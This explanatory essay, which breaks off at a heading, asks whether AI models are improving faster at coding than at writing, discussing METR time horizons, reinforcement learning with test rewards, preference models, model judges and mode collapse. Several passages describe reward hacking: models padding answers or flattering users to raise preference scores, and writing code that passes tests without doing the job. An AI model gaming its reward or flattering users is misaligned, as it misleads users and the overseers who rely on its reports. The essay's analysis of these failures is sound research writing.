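# Is AI improving faster at coding than at writing, and what would that say about progress in other fields?

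## What it means to say coding is ahead of writing

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, which can be an essay or a piece of software. Models now have very different reputations for the two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives models the same tasks. METR's best-known chart, as reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, shows that the length of task models complete 80% of the time rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the skills models need for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

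Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, spent 2024 to 2026 writing a textbook on how developers train language models. He half expected the models to make the book obsolete before it came out, but they did not. In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, he says he used models for typos, equations and file conversions, but kept only a few sentences of their prose, well under 1% of the book. Lambert judges that over the same years models went from okay to superhuman at coding and mathematics. Blind tests of models' prose show more mixed results. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred human passages to those a model wrote from prompts alone, but tended to prefer the model's passages once researchers had trained it on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

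The gap between coding and writing matters to anyone who uses progress in coding to predict progress in medicine, law or science. Lambert infers from it that a model that cannot organise the established science of its own field into a readable chapter is unlikely to solve open-ended scientific problems without human guidance. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described a similar split in METR's results. Models kept improving at tasks that a program can check, but when they designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Lambert's inference depends on whether prose and science are hard for the same reason, and people who agree that coding is ahead of writing disagree about why.

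### How one machine comes to write both

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) processes a very large amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation more probable. Novels, manuals and computer programs are all text, so the network learns to continue a sonnet and a Python script by the same method.

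The second stage is post-training, which shapes how the model answers and what it is good at. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or have it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well. For code, the score can be a verifiable reward, calculated by running the program against tests. For prose, the score more often comes from a preference model, a second network trained on people's choices between outputs.

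An early experiment shows how much the training material matters. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 small programming problems, each with several automatic tests. GPT-3, then OpenAI's general text model, solved none of them. The team continued a GPT model's prediction training on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. The resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% on the first try, and further training on correct, self-contained functions raised that to 37.7%. GPT-J, a model built outside OpenAI whose training text was about 8% code, solved 11.4%.

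The team was surprised that a network already trained on a great deal of general text ended up no better at code than one that started untrained, although it learned faster. The result is from 2021 and involved small models and short functions, so it is weak evidence about today's systems. Still, it shows that a single model can have both skills without one improving the other much.

### Level and rate

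"Coding is ahead of writing" can mean that models are better at coding than at writing, relative to professionals, at a given date (a level gap), or that they are improving faster at coding by the same standard over a period (a rate gap). Either can exist without the other. If models had led in coding by the same margin for five years, there would be a level gap but no rate gap. Or their code might be catching up quickly while their prose is still closer to a professional's, because they learned fluent English early. Most complaints about AI prose are about its level, but the question of which skill is improving faster is about the rate.

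The coding evidence is more reliable about how fast models are improving than about how capable they are at a given time. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known, although it often rests on a few attempts or an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the pace of doubling changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A blind test of prose measures a model's level against the particular writers who took part, but gives no rate of improvement until somebody repeats it with later models.

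There is some evidence that AI progress in coding has sped up. The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. That is a reason to suspect that AI is improving faster at coding than at writing, though a speed-up in one field does not by itself show how fast AI is improving in another.

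The deeper trouble is that the two fields have no common unit. METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the formula METR first used to estimate it. If *p* is a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, then

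$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where α reflects the model's ability and β says how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At even odds the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β, and it doubles whenever α/β rises by one.

Researchers usually test prose by blind pairwise comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two texts without knowing who or what wrote them. The standard formula for such contests looks much the same. If *w* is the machine's win rate, then

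$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = a - b$$

where *a* is the strength of the machine's text and *b* that of the human's. Here the rival text has taken the place of the clock.

Suppose a model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, reaching eight hours after a year. Suppose the odds of readers choosing the machine's passage start even and also double every four months. The win rate then goes from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. The time horizon and the odds have both doubled three times, but on a chart the time horizon rises more and more steeply while the win rate levels off below 100%. The chart also doesn't show how many hours of programming are equivalent to a percentage point of reader preference.

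Even within a field, progress is hard to measure in consistent units. Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Measured writing quality depends on who judges it. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert and lay readers' verdicts on quality differed by 38.7 percentage points when the model worked from prompts, and by 6.7 points after it was trained on a chosen author's books.

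Comparing models with professionals in each field avoids some of this difficulty, because it ranks a model among people paid to do the work. The comparison is still rough, since novelists face a much harsher selection to get published than programmers do to get hired. "As good as a professional" may therefore be a higher standard in writing than in coding.

### Which writing, and which coding

Writing includes at least three kinds of work. The first is routine business text, such as announcements, summaries and marketing copy, where readers want information and will accept mediocre style. The second is long explanatory non-fiction, which has to sustain an argument over several chapters. Lambert finds that models can get a sentence right but produce chapters with muddled organisation and occasional conceptual errors, and estimates that they save an expert author 10% to 20% of the effort. The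 third is literary prose, which depends on voice and surprise. The evidence on it comes mostly from short samples. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* used passages of at most 450 words, and a model's success at that length doesn't show that it can sustain a novel.

Coding divides in a similar way. Chen and colleagues' problems were short and well specified, with tests that settled whether an answer was right, but long projects are messier. Naam compared benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. On real work, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools) and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks gave lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Part of that gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes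 generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. For software to be maintainable, other people must also be able to read the code and build on it. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that models do substantially worse when they are scored on the work as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

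The answer depends on which kinds of coding and writing one compares. Coding looks far ahead if one compares short, testable functions with literary fiction. Textbooks and large software projects show similar weaknesses, since in both the parts may be sound while the whole is incoherent. In other comparisons, writing looks ahead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put its agents' success rate at 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the same data showed 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. These figures make it hard to claim that every kind of coding is ahead of every kind of writing. They don't show that the models write at a professional level, because they measure task completion, and an internal update may only need to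 be clear and correct to count as complete.

### How expectations changed

In the early 2020s, AI looked better at prose than at code. Lambert recalls Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that much of GPT-3's early business was copywriting. GPT-3 could also write simple programs from descriptions. Chen and colleagues found this ability rudimentary but exciting, because nobody had explicitly trained the model for it. Altman later called GPT-3 the first glimmer of a machine passing the "spiritual Turing test", a reference to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's.

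In 2025 it was news when a model wrote a good story. On 11 March Altman posted on X that OpenAI had trained a model that was good at creative writing, and he included its response to a prompt for a metafictional short story about AI and grief. The story's narrator is a language model. A woman named Mila gives it old messages from Kai, whom she has lost, so that it can imitate Kai's voice. The narrator repeatedly interrupts the story to admit that it invented both characters to satisfy the prompt.

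Readers disagreed about the story. The blog post *They Took MY Job?* by thezvi reprints it along with the reactions. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about software and finance, found it "genuinely moving". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called it slop and posted a rival story from the same prompt. Axios' *AI's creative block* (2025) called it "more exercise than expression". Part of the disagreement was over what standard to use. One admirer complained that critics were comparing the story to Borges, and thezvi thought that AIs cannot write good fiction yet and that almost no people can either.

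That October the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman how good GPT-6 would be at poetry. Cowen guessed that within a year some OpenAI model would match the median poem by Pablo Neruda. Altman would not say whether it would be GPT-6 or GPT-7, but expected a model to produce "a real poet's okay poem". Sun (2026), in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, contrasted that modest expectation with Altman's forecast that AI would soon discover all of physics, and asked why his optimism did not extend to literature. Altman was less modest elsewhere in the interview, published by Conversations with Tyler as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. When Cowen doubted that a model would ever write a poem worth ten out of ten, Altman replied, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care", because readers care that a person wrote it. Altman added that people who cannot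 write such a poem might still recognise one, and that their judgments could be used to train models. The year Cowen allowed has since passed, but he gave no test for whether his guess was right.

### Three explanations and their forecasts

Sun interviewed researchers, engineers, authors and data labellers, and attributed the lag in writing to the difficulty of judging prose, the low priority companies give it, and the models' lack of lived experience. If that last explanation is true, lack of experience might limit AI's literature but be of little use for forecasting progress in mathematics or logistics. Three other explanations are more relevant to progress in other fields.

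One explanation for coding's lead is that a computer can check code but not prose. On this view, progress in any field depends on how easily and reliably a machine can tell good work from bad, so a forecaster should expect slow progress where quality is a matter of judgement or takes years to become clear.

Another possible explanation is that developers train their models for other things, and some of that training makes the writing worse. The lag would then reflect developers' priorities more than the difficulty of writing well, and a neglected field could improve quickly once a developer decided to work on it.

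The third is that models may be improving at similar speeds in coding and writing, but the coding gains are easier to see in the market because a buyer can use a flawed program and repair it, while a nearly good novel is of little use. If so, a field can look stalled for years and then change abruptly when quality reaches the lowest level its buyers will accept.

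## The view that coding leads because code can be checked

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, compares AI with earlier software in his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*. In the 1980s, you could guess which jobs computers would take over by asking whether the work followed a fixed procedure that a programmer could spell out, as typing and bookkeeping did. To build a neural network, developers choose a goal instead of writing out a procedure, and a training program searches for network settings that score well on that goal. Karpathy concludes that the question to ask about a job now is whether a computer can score the result, because this kind of software "easily automates what you can verify".

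For a model to practise a task, Karpathy says, it must be able to start afresh, make a great many attempts and have each one rewarded automatically. Coding meets all three conditions because a computer can restore a project to its earlier state in seconds, run thousands of attempts at once and test every result. Puzzles with known answers also qualify, and Karpathy includes maximising the time people spend watching videos. "Verifiable" here means only that a computer can measure the result, whether or not the result benefits anyone.

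Where these conditions fail, models have to learn a skill by imitating human examples, or through improvement that happens to carry over from other tasks. Karpathy expects slower progress on such skills, including creative work, strategy and anything that depends on context and common sense. The view therefore predicts that prose will still improve, but by weaker methods, and that models will be oddly uneven. In a talk to company founders, published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), Karpathy complained that a leading model could restructure a 100,000-line program, yet would advise someone who wanted to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away.

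### How a model learns from tests

The training method behind this argument is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's verdict that in 2025 it became the major new stage in building a language model. In a common version, the training program gives the model one programming problem and collects several attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks each fragment of text partly at random. The program then runs the tests on every attempt, records a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

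$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and sd is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Researchers call *A*ᵢ the attempt's advantage. Finally, the program adjusts the network to make the fragments in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable, with larger advantages leading to larger adjustments.

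If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. A pass gets three times the weight of a failure because passes are rarer. If only one of the eight attempts passed, it would score +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they need harder ones as it improves.

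Nobody shows the model a correct solution during this training, so the people who set the problems don't need to be better programmers than the model. A model that imitates experts has little to learn from them once it matches them, but tests keep rewarding better solutions for as long as someone can write harder tests. Karpathy says that models trained this way come up with strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps, because those strategies pass more tests.

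### Errors that pile up

Lambert's experience with the textbook suggests that this training helped models with long pieces of work. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the chapters were muddled because the models kept adding material without revising and connecting the parts, so mistakes accumulated. Lambert recalls that code and mathematics used to have the same compounding errors, and calls verifiable rewards "a truly magical solution in reducing them".

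Such errors compound over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A test of the finished program penalises a mistake wherever it happened, so training favours attempts in which the model made fewer slips or noticed and repaired them. A book chapter has no equivalent test that would fail if a term were used in different senses on pages 3 and 30.

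Lambert's account is one expert's judgment from one book, and it includes other causes. Lambert thinks that writing lacks good training data and that models put too little work into each draft. When asked for a great poem about a goldfish, Claude Fable 5, by its own description, made a minimal plan and then wrote the poem straight out. Lambert suggests making models work much longer and consult other models' opinions before they answer. That would probably help, but a model that writes five poems still needs some way to tell which is best, whereas a coding model can run tests to choose among five solutions.

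A similar split shows up within coding. Karpathy finds that code from models often works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. When he tried to reduce a program for training language models to its simplest form, he repeatedly asked for further simplification without success. He guesses that training doesn't reward elegance, or that the reward isn't good enough. This is useful support for the verifiability view because it compares two qualities of the same program by the same model. However, the cause is still only a guess, and Karpathy adds that nothing fundamental prevents improvement and that the labs just haven't done it yet.

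### Why prose gets a weaker signal

Altman's suggestion of training models on people's judgments of prose is reasonable, but it would require a lot of reading. A 1,000-word story takes about four minutes to read, so a group of eight takes about half an hour. Ten thousand such groups would take more than 5,000 hours, or over two and a half years of full-time reading, and the readers would have to start again whenever the developer changed the training.

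Developers get round this with a preference model, which learns from a limited number of human choices and can then score texts that nobody has read. This second network gives each text a score *r*, and the formula for blind pairwise comparison, rearranged, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. In training, the score replaces the test result.

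A score learned from readers' preferences is a much worse signal than a test result, partly because readers disagree, lay readers especially. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the better-written of two passages. The network learns to score that passage only 0.41 points higher, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6. If 60% of readers also prefer the longer of two equally good passages, the longer one also scores 0.41 points higher. A model in training can add words far more easily than it can write better, so its answers grow longer. If readers slightly prefer answers that praise them, the same process produces flattery.

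Researchers call it reward hacking when a score goes up but the quality it was meant to measure does not. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models to write, treats a bias towards wordiness as a common example in preference models that give each text a single score. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, has been enough of a problem that OpenAI published a post in 2025 on what it had missed about the behaviour. Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory* lists that post among many reports of models going wrong in similar ways.

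Models can cheat on tests too, by writing code that passes them without doing the job. But a developer who discovers the trick can add a test for it, and that test will give the same result every time it runs on the same code. To correct a preference model, developers have to collect more human choices and hope that training on them fixes the problem.

No simple formula could replace the readers either. One candidate counts how many of a text's word sequences appear in no earlier text, on the theory that creative writing is original. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared that count with human judgments and found that people did not consider 91% of the highly novel expressions creative. Using the count as a training reward would mostly reward odd combinations of words.

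### Models that admire nonsense

If people are too slow to grade prose and formulas are too crude, a developer can ask another language model to do it. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report published by The Star, describes experiments in which Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how well OpenAI's models grade prose.

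Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He rewrote them many times, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of ten. The most extreme versions were close to meaningless. The models gave a high rating to one that contained an "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", and they consistently rated nonsense above plainer text. They still did this with their reasoning features turned on, which let a model work through a problem before it answers. Inserting nonsense into arguments also changed the models' verdicts on them.

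The tests covered models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, which was new when AFP reported in March 2026. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August, GPT began to describe some of the test phrases as a "literary experiment". Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI had noticed and taught the chatbot to recognise them. If so, the correction changed how the chatbot responded to those phrases but not its underlying taste, since later versions were still fooled by new ones.

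Henry Shevlin, who studies AI at the University of Cambridge and was not involved in the work, said the models' judgment had been short-circuited but doubted that people are very different. Plenty of readers have admired prose they couldn't follow. But a model judge with a weakness for grand phrases could have far more influence than a human critic who reads a few manuscripts a week. It could score millions of drafts during training, and the writing model would learn to produce more and more of what the judge liked. Heilig worries about this because companies increasingly use models to judge other models' work, and says the tests showed the effect passing from one version to another. However, Heilig tested released chatbots, and a company may train its judges differently, so the results are better evidence of a danger in this training method than of what went wrong with any particular model's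 prose.

Model judges' ratings also depend on things outside the text. Antipodes' *Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, a blog post about using models to assess fiction, reports that they overrate work that appears to be the user's own and can become needlessly harsh when told to be critical. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites studies in which people showed a similar bias, finding the same article less meaningful and less trustworthy when it was labeled as machine-written. These biases are less serious for training than a preference for nonsense, because a developer can hide the author's identity and keep the instructions the same for every draft.

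### How many choices a paragraph holds

The novelist Robin Sloan gives a different reason why prose is harder. Birchtree's *Code is easy, writing is hard (for a robot)* quotes him as saying that even the funkiest JavaScript function holds "many fewer choices than a paragraph of prose".

Sloan's claim is doubtful if taken literally, because a programmer can name the variables anything, put many of the steps in a different order and divide the work in dozens of ways. But most of those choices make no difference to the person who runs the program, who wouldn't notice if one function were replaced by another that always returns the same answers. In a paragraph, changing even one word can alter the tone or spoil a joke. The claim is stronger if it is only about choices that affect the result.

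This adds to Karpathy's argument, because a model might learn more slowly from even a perfect judge of prose than from a set of tests. A test gives the training program a single yes or no about a whole attempt, and so does a reader who picks one of two passages. That answer is more informative when only a few of the choices in the attempt mattered. When hundreds of them each mattered a little, as they may in prose, training takes many more answers to identify the ones that helped.

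Sloan goes further and thinks no model of this kind will match a particular writer's style, because it would have to simulate the writer's whole mind, body and history. The blind tests of models trained on a single author's books don't support that for short passages. Sloan may still be right about whole books, where more of a writer's history can show.

### Making prose partly checkable

The main objection to the verifiability view is that it treats checking as something a field either allows or doesn't. Karpathy largely accepts this, and said in the talk to founders that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. For writing, he said, one could imagine a council of model judges that would produce "something reasonable". In 2025 and 2026, several teams tried to build such judges.

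Some evidence suggests that models can tell good writing from bad. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) asked a DeepSeek model to sort 30 real texts into six tiers of quality, from canonical literature down to anonymous forum posts. Over five runs, it put 79.3% of the texts in the right tier, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Its written reasoning gave intention and craft more weight than correctness. But this task was easier than judging writing during training. The model's training data may well have included the classics and discussion of their reputation. A judge in training has to rank eight drafts by the same model on the same subject, which differ much less in quality than a classic and a forum post.

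*UniCreative* deals with a harder comparison, using a judge that reads two pieces of writing for the same request, writes criteria for that request, and then picks the better piece. Comparing two texts directly should allow less reward hacking than scoring each one separately, because a longer text can no longer win just by collecting points on a general scale. The judge first had to be trained on examples of people's preferences to keep its reasoning stable. It agreed with the recorded preferences 80.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model released in 2025, and about 78% for the best judges that give a verdict without reasoning.

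The specialised judge still disagrees with people about one time in five. Adding more judges, as Karpathy's council does, would help if their mistakes were independent. A majority vote of five such judges, each right 80.7% of the time, would be right about 95% of the time. But judges built from similar models are likely to make similar mistakes, and then a vote only makes a wrong verdict look more certain. Heilig's results suggest this happens, since successive versions of GPT rated the same sort of nonsense highly. Judges from different companies might share fewer mistakes.

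Another approach is to break "good" into more specific questions. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers had a model write 1,000-word stories on set topics, which an expert evaluator scored. A model then turned the evaluator's scores and judgments into a detailed rubric, with a weight for each criterion, that a weaker and cheaper model could apply. The instructions for writing the rubric require only that the weaker model and the expert evaluator agree on advantage, not on the score itself.

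The formula for advantage shows why that is enough. Suppose the expert gives three stories 4, 6 and 8, and the cheap grader gives them 7, 8 and 9. The cheap grader is too generous and uses too narrow a range. But after the training program subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so they have the same effect on the model. The cheap grader only has to rank the stories correctly and get the relative sizes of the gaps between them roughly right. This is easier than scoring each story accurately, but it doesn't correct any fault that the expert and the cheap grader share.

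*Writer-R1* (2026) uses the same rubrics to guide the model while it writes and to calculate its reward. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a judge that explains its verdict on a story, on the grounds that a score alone doesn't show why one story is better than another. Both methods should help with faults that people can name, such as a plot that contradicts itself or an ending that ignores the request. They are less likely to help with a story that meets every criterion and is still dull. And when a rubric has guided a model's writing, a high score on that rubric is poor evidence that the model writes well, which only readers who haven't seen the rubric can settle.

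No general solution has appeared. In the summer of 2025, rumours spread that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would extend this kind of training to every field. Nothing concrete had come of it by the time GPT-5.4 was among the newest models, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

The objection therefore weakens the view but doesn't refute it. Prose can be checked, but the quick checks are less accurate and easier to fool than a good set of tests. The objection also suggests that some kinds of prose will improve sooner than others. A model judge can check a textbook fairly reliably for undefined terms, contradictions and missing steps, but it can't reliably assess surprise or voice in a story. Lambert, drawing on experience, also expects models to master long explanatory writing before creative writing.

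### What the view predicts for other fields

If Karpathy is right, the way to forecast progress in a field is to ask how well its tasks meet the three conditions. Applied to a few examples, they give roughly these answers:

| Task | Can a model start again? | Are many attempts cheap? | Is there an automatic reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug in tested software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing a proof that a computer can check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
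| Writing a short story | Yes | Yes | Only from an imperfect judge |
| Finding a drug that helps patients | Only with new patients | No | Yes, but after months or years |
| Choosing a company's strategy | No | No | Late, and mixed up with luck |

Writing and medicine are both hard to check, but for different reasons. A model can produce a thousand stories in an afternoon, but it is hard to tell which are good. Doctors can measure fairly well whether a drug worked, but trials are slow. Models that are better at judging quality might therefore transform fiction but do little for drug discovery, where faster experiments or accurate simulations would matter more. On this view, slow progress in writing is a poor guide to progress in medicine, but a better guide to fields such as consulting or teaching materials, where a model can make many attempts quickly and quality is a matter of judgment.

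If this view is right, progress should also vary by task rather than by profession. It is easy to check a lawyer's citations against a database but hard to check a decision to settle a case. In science, models should improve quickly at proofs, calculations with known answers and code, and slowly at choosing which problem to work on. Lambert's doubts about models doing open-ended science fit this forecast. They rest on the idea that insight depends on compressing knowledge, which the models' long prose fails to do. For now, Lambert expects models to solve the easier problems and connect distant fields. Even large advances in mathematics wouldn't count against the view, because a computer can check a proof.

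Comparing code with prose can't test this view by itself, because code is valuable as well as easy to check, and the companies that build the models have worked hard on it. By April 2026, Karpathy had come to think the pattern was some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", and he told founders to look for valuable tasks that a computer can check but that the large companies have neglected. Those tasks would make a better test. If general models are already good at them, the skill must have carried over from other training, and ease of checking may matter less than Karpathy supposed. If models are bad at them until somebody builds the checks and does the training, a field needs a developer's attention as well as a way to check the work.

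## The view that writing lags because developers train for other things

At a town hall for developers on 26 January 2026, someone asked Altman why users found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had introduced in February 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglects one thing while working on another. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reported weeks of similar complaints before the town hall.

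This is evidence against the view that prose lags only because computers can't check it. Prose was no harder to check when OpenAI built GPT-5.2 than when it built GPT-4.5, so that difficulty might explain why the newer model wrote no better, but not why it wrote worse. Still, Altman was answering complaints, not reporting a measurement, and a chief executive would probably rather admit to neglecting a problem than to being unable to solve it.

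### How ordinary training works against prose

Lambert helps develop Olmo, a family of language models whose makers publish intermediate versions. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, he argues that developers could train a model to be a great writer, but many of their usual practices work against this.

The first problem is that style competes with other training goals, such as helpfulness, clarity and honesty. Suppose the training score is the sum of five qualities, including style, that vary equally and independently from draft to draft. Style then accounts for a fifth of the variance in the total, and its correlation with the total is 1/√5, about 0.45. A well-written draft will often score lower than a duller one that is slightly more helpful. Lambert adds that style is harder to measure than the other goals, so this explanation overlaps with the verifiability view.

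Developers also average the tastes of very different readers. Suppose a third of readers like ornate prose best, a third like terse prose and a third like comic prose, and that everyone's second choice is a neutral style. Neutral prose is nobody's favourite, but it beats each of the others by two to one in blind comparisons. A preference model will therefore score it 0.69 points higher than each of them, since σ(0.69) is about two-thirds.

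Companies often pay the people who compare answers a fixed sum per item. Someone who spends eight minutes on a subtle passage instead of four earns half as much per hour, so they have a reason to favour text they can take in quickly. The instructions can also be crude. Sun spoke to a "Writing Evaluator" for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, who had to judge tone by counting exclamation marks and grade fan fiction for "factuality".

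Many customers wouldn't want better prose anyway. Lambert thinks that most ChatGPT users want to skim for information, and that good writing takes longer to read. He says a literary style would make AI worse for most of his purposes, and that nobody will read most of the text that AI agents produce.

Finally, developers train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects and avoid strong opinions, whereas Lambert thinks the best writing openly takes a position. He suggests that the best AI writer relative to its intelligence was the original Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which Microsoft quickly restricted after it behaved wildly with users. A company might know how to make its model a more interesting writer and decide not to.

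Lambert offers these explanations as an insider and doesn't estimate how much each one matters. Some of the proposed causes would be easy to remove. For example, a company could start paying its labellers by the hour. Others are inherent in selling one assistant to everybody.

### How post-training narrows a model's range

Several of these causes contribute to what researchers call mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving much the same answer when many different ones would do. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an early case that this explains bad AI writing. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern observed that GPT-4 was vastly better at programming than the GPT-3 of June 2020, yet fiction Gwern had generated with the older model still read well. Gwern also blamed post-training for ChatGPT's struggle to write poems that didn't rhyme, which some researchers took for an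 inherent weakness of language models. Gwern argued that a chatbot's dull prose sets only a lower limit on how well the underlying network can write. There might be an "overhang" of unused ability, which somebody could release suddenly with a new model that hadn't been through the same training.

A dull story is consistent with hidden talent, but also with no talent. It is at least clear how post-training could hide it. A common method rewards the model for high scores from a preference model and penalises it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The best balance between the two is

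$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of writing text *y*, *r*(*y*) is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to open a story with a quiet scene or an argument, and 60% of readers prefer the quiet scene, which therefore scores 0.41 points higher. If β is 1, the trained model opens quietly 60% of the time, which matches the split among readers. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds become *e* to the power 4.1, or about 60 to 1, and the model opens quietly 98% of the time. A mild preference has become a fixed habit.

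Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the narrowing in a small Olmo 3 model. They generated 16 responses to each story prompt and calculated how many distinct stories these amounted to, based on differences in meaning. The base model, before post-training, produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, while the fully trained versions produced about 2.6.

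Yet a model judge chose the trained versions' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Model judges are poor judges of writing in some respects, but that margin is hard to dismiss. It counts against the simplest reading of Gwern's argument, that a model is already a fine writer before it is trained into a chatbot. Lambert also finds base models too unreliable to be great writers, though he thinks they show that great writing is possible.

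The results better support the idea that developers' choices determine how much variety a model loses. One version of Olmo, trained on examples written by only two other models, lost 62% of its variety at that stage, averaged over 15 kinds of task. When the developers retrained it on examples from a wider range of sources, it regained a median of 40% of the loss, although preference training then removed much of the gain. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks such as code and mathematics kept 93% of their variety on average, and the judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's. At least on this small scale, training a model to code doesn't seem to make its prose less varied by itself, and the loss of variety came from the examples and preferences that developers used to turn the model into an assistant.

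Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave a larger Olmo model the openings of published stories, had it continue them at four stages of training, and compared the results with the originals. For stories from *The New Yorker*, an automatic classifier found conflict in about 20% of the human authors' sentences, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the fully trained model's. Emotionally neutral sentences made up 29% of the originals, 13% of the base model's continuations and 45% of the fully trained model's. The base model was melodramatic, and post-training overcorrected, leaving the prose flatter than a person's.

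Variation in style from one story to the next fell from six times the human level to about half the human level. The trained model wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or one from a self-publishing website, so its style differed most from the literary fiction. Li and colleagues could not determine which training data caused the change, and they didn't ask readers whether the more uniform stories were worse. They cite other researchers who traced the stock names and settings of AI stories to preference data rather than to the text used in prediction training.

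After all this training, models can still produce a wide range of words. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models. Every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of words made up 46% to 62% of each model's usage, compared with 25% in a collection of published human poems. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human collection was far smaller and the share tends to rise as a collection grows.

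Habits that differ between models are better evidence that training matters. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. A weakness common to all language models wouldn't explain a habit found in only one family, so the habit probably comes from how Google trained it. But a model with a large unused vocabulary wouldn't necessarily use those words well.

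### What better prose would earn

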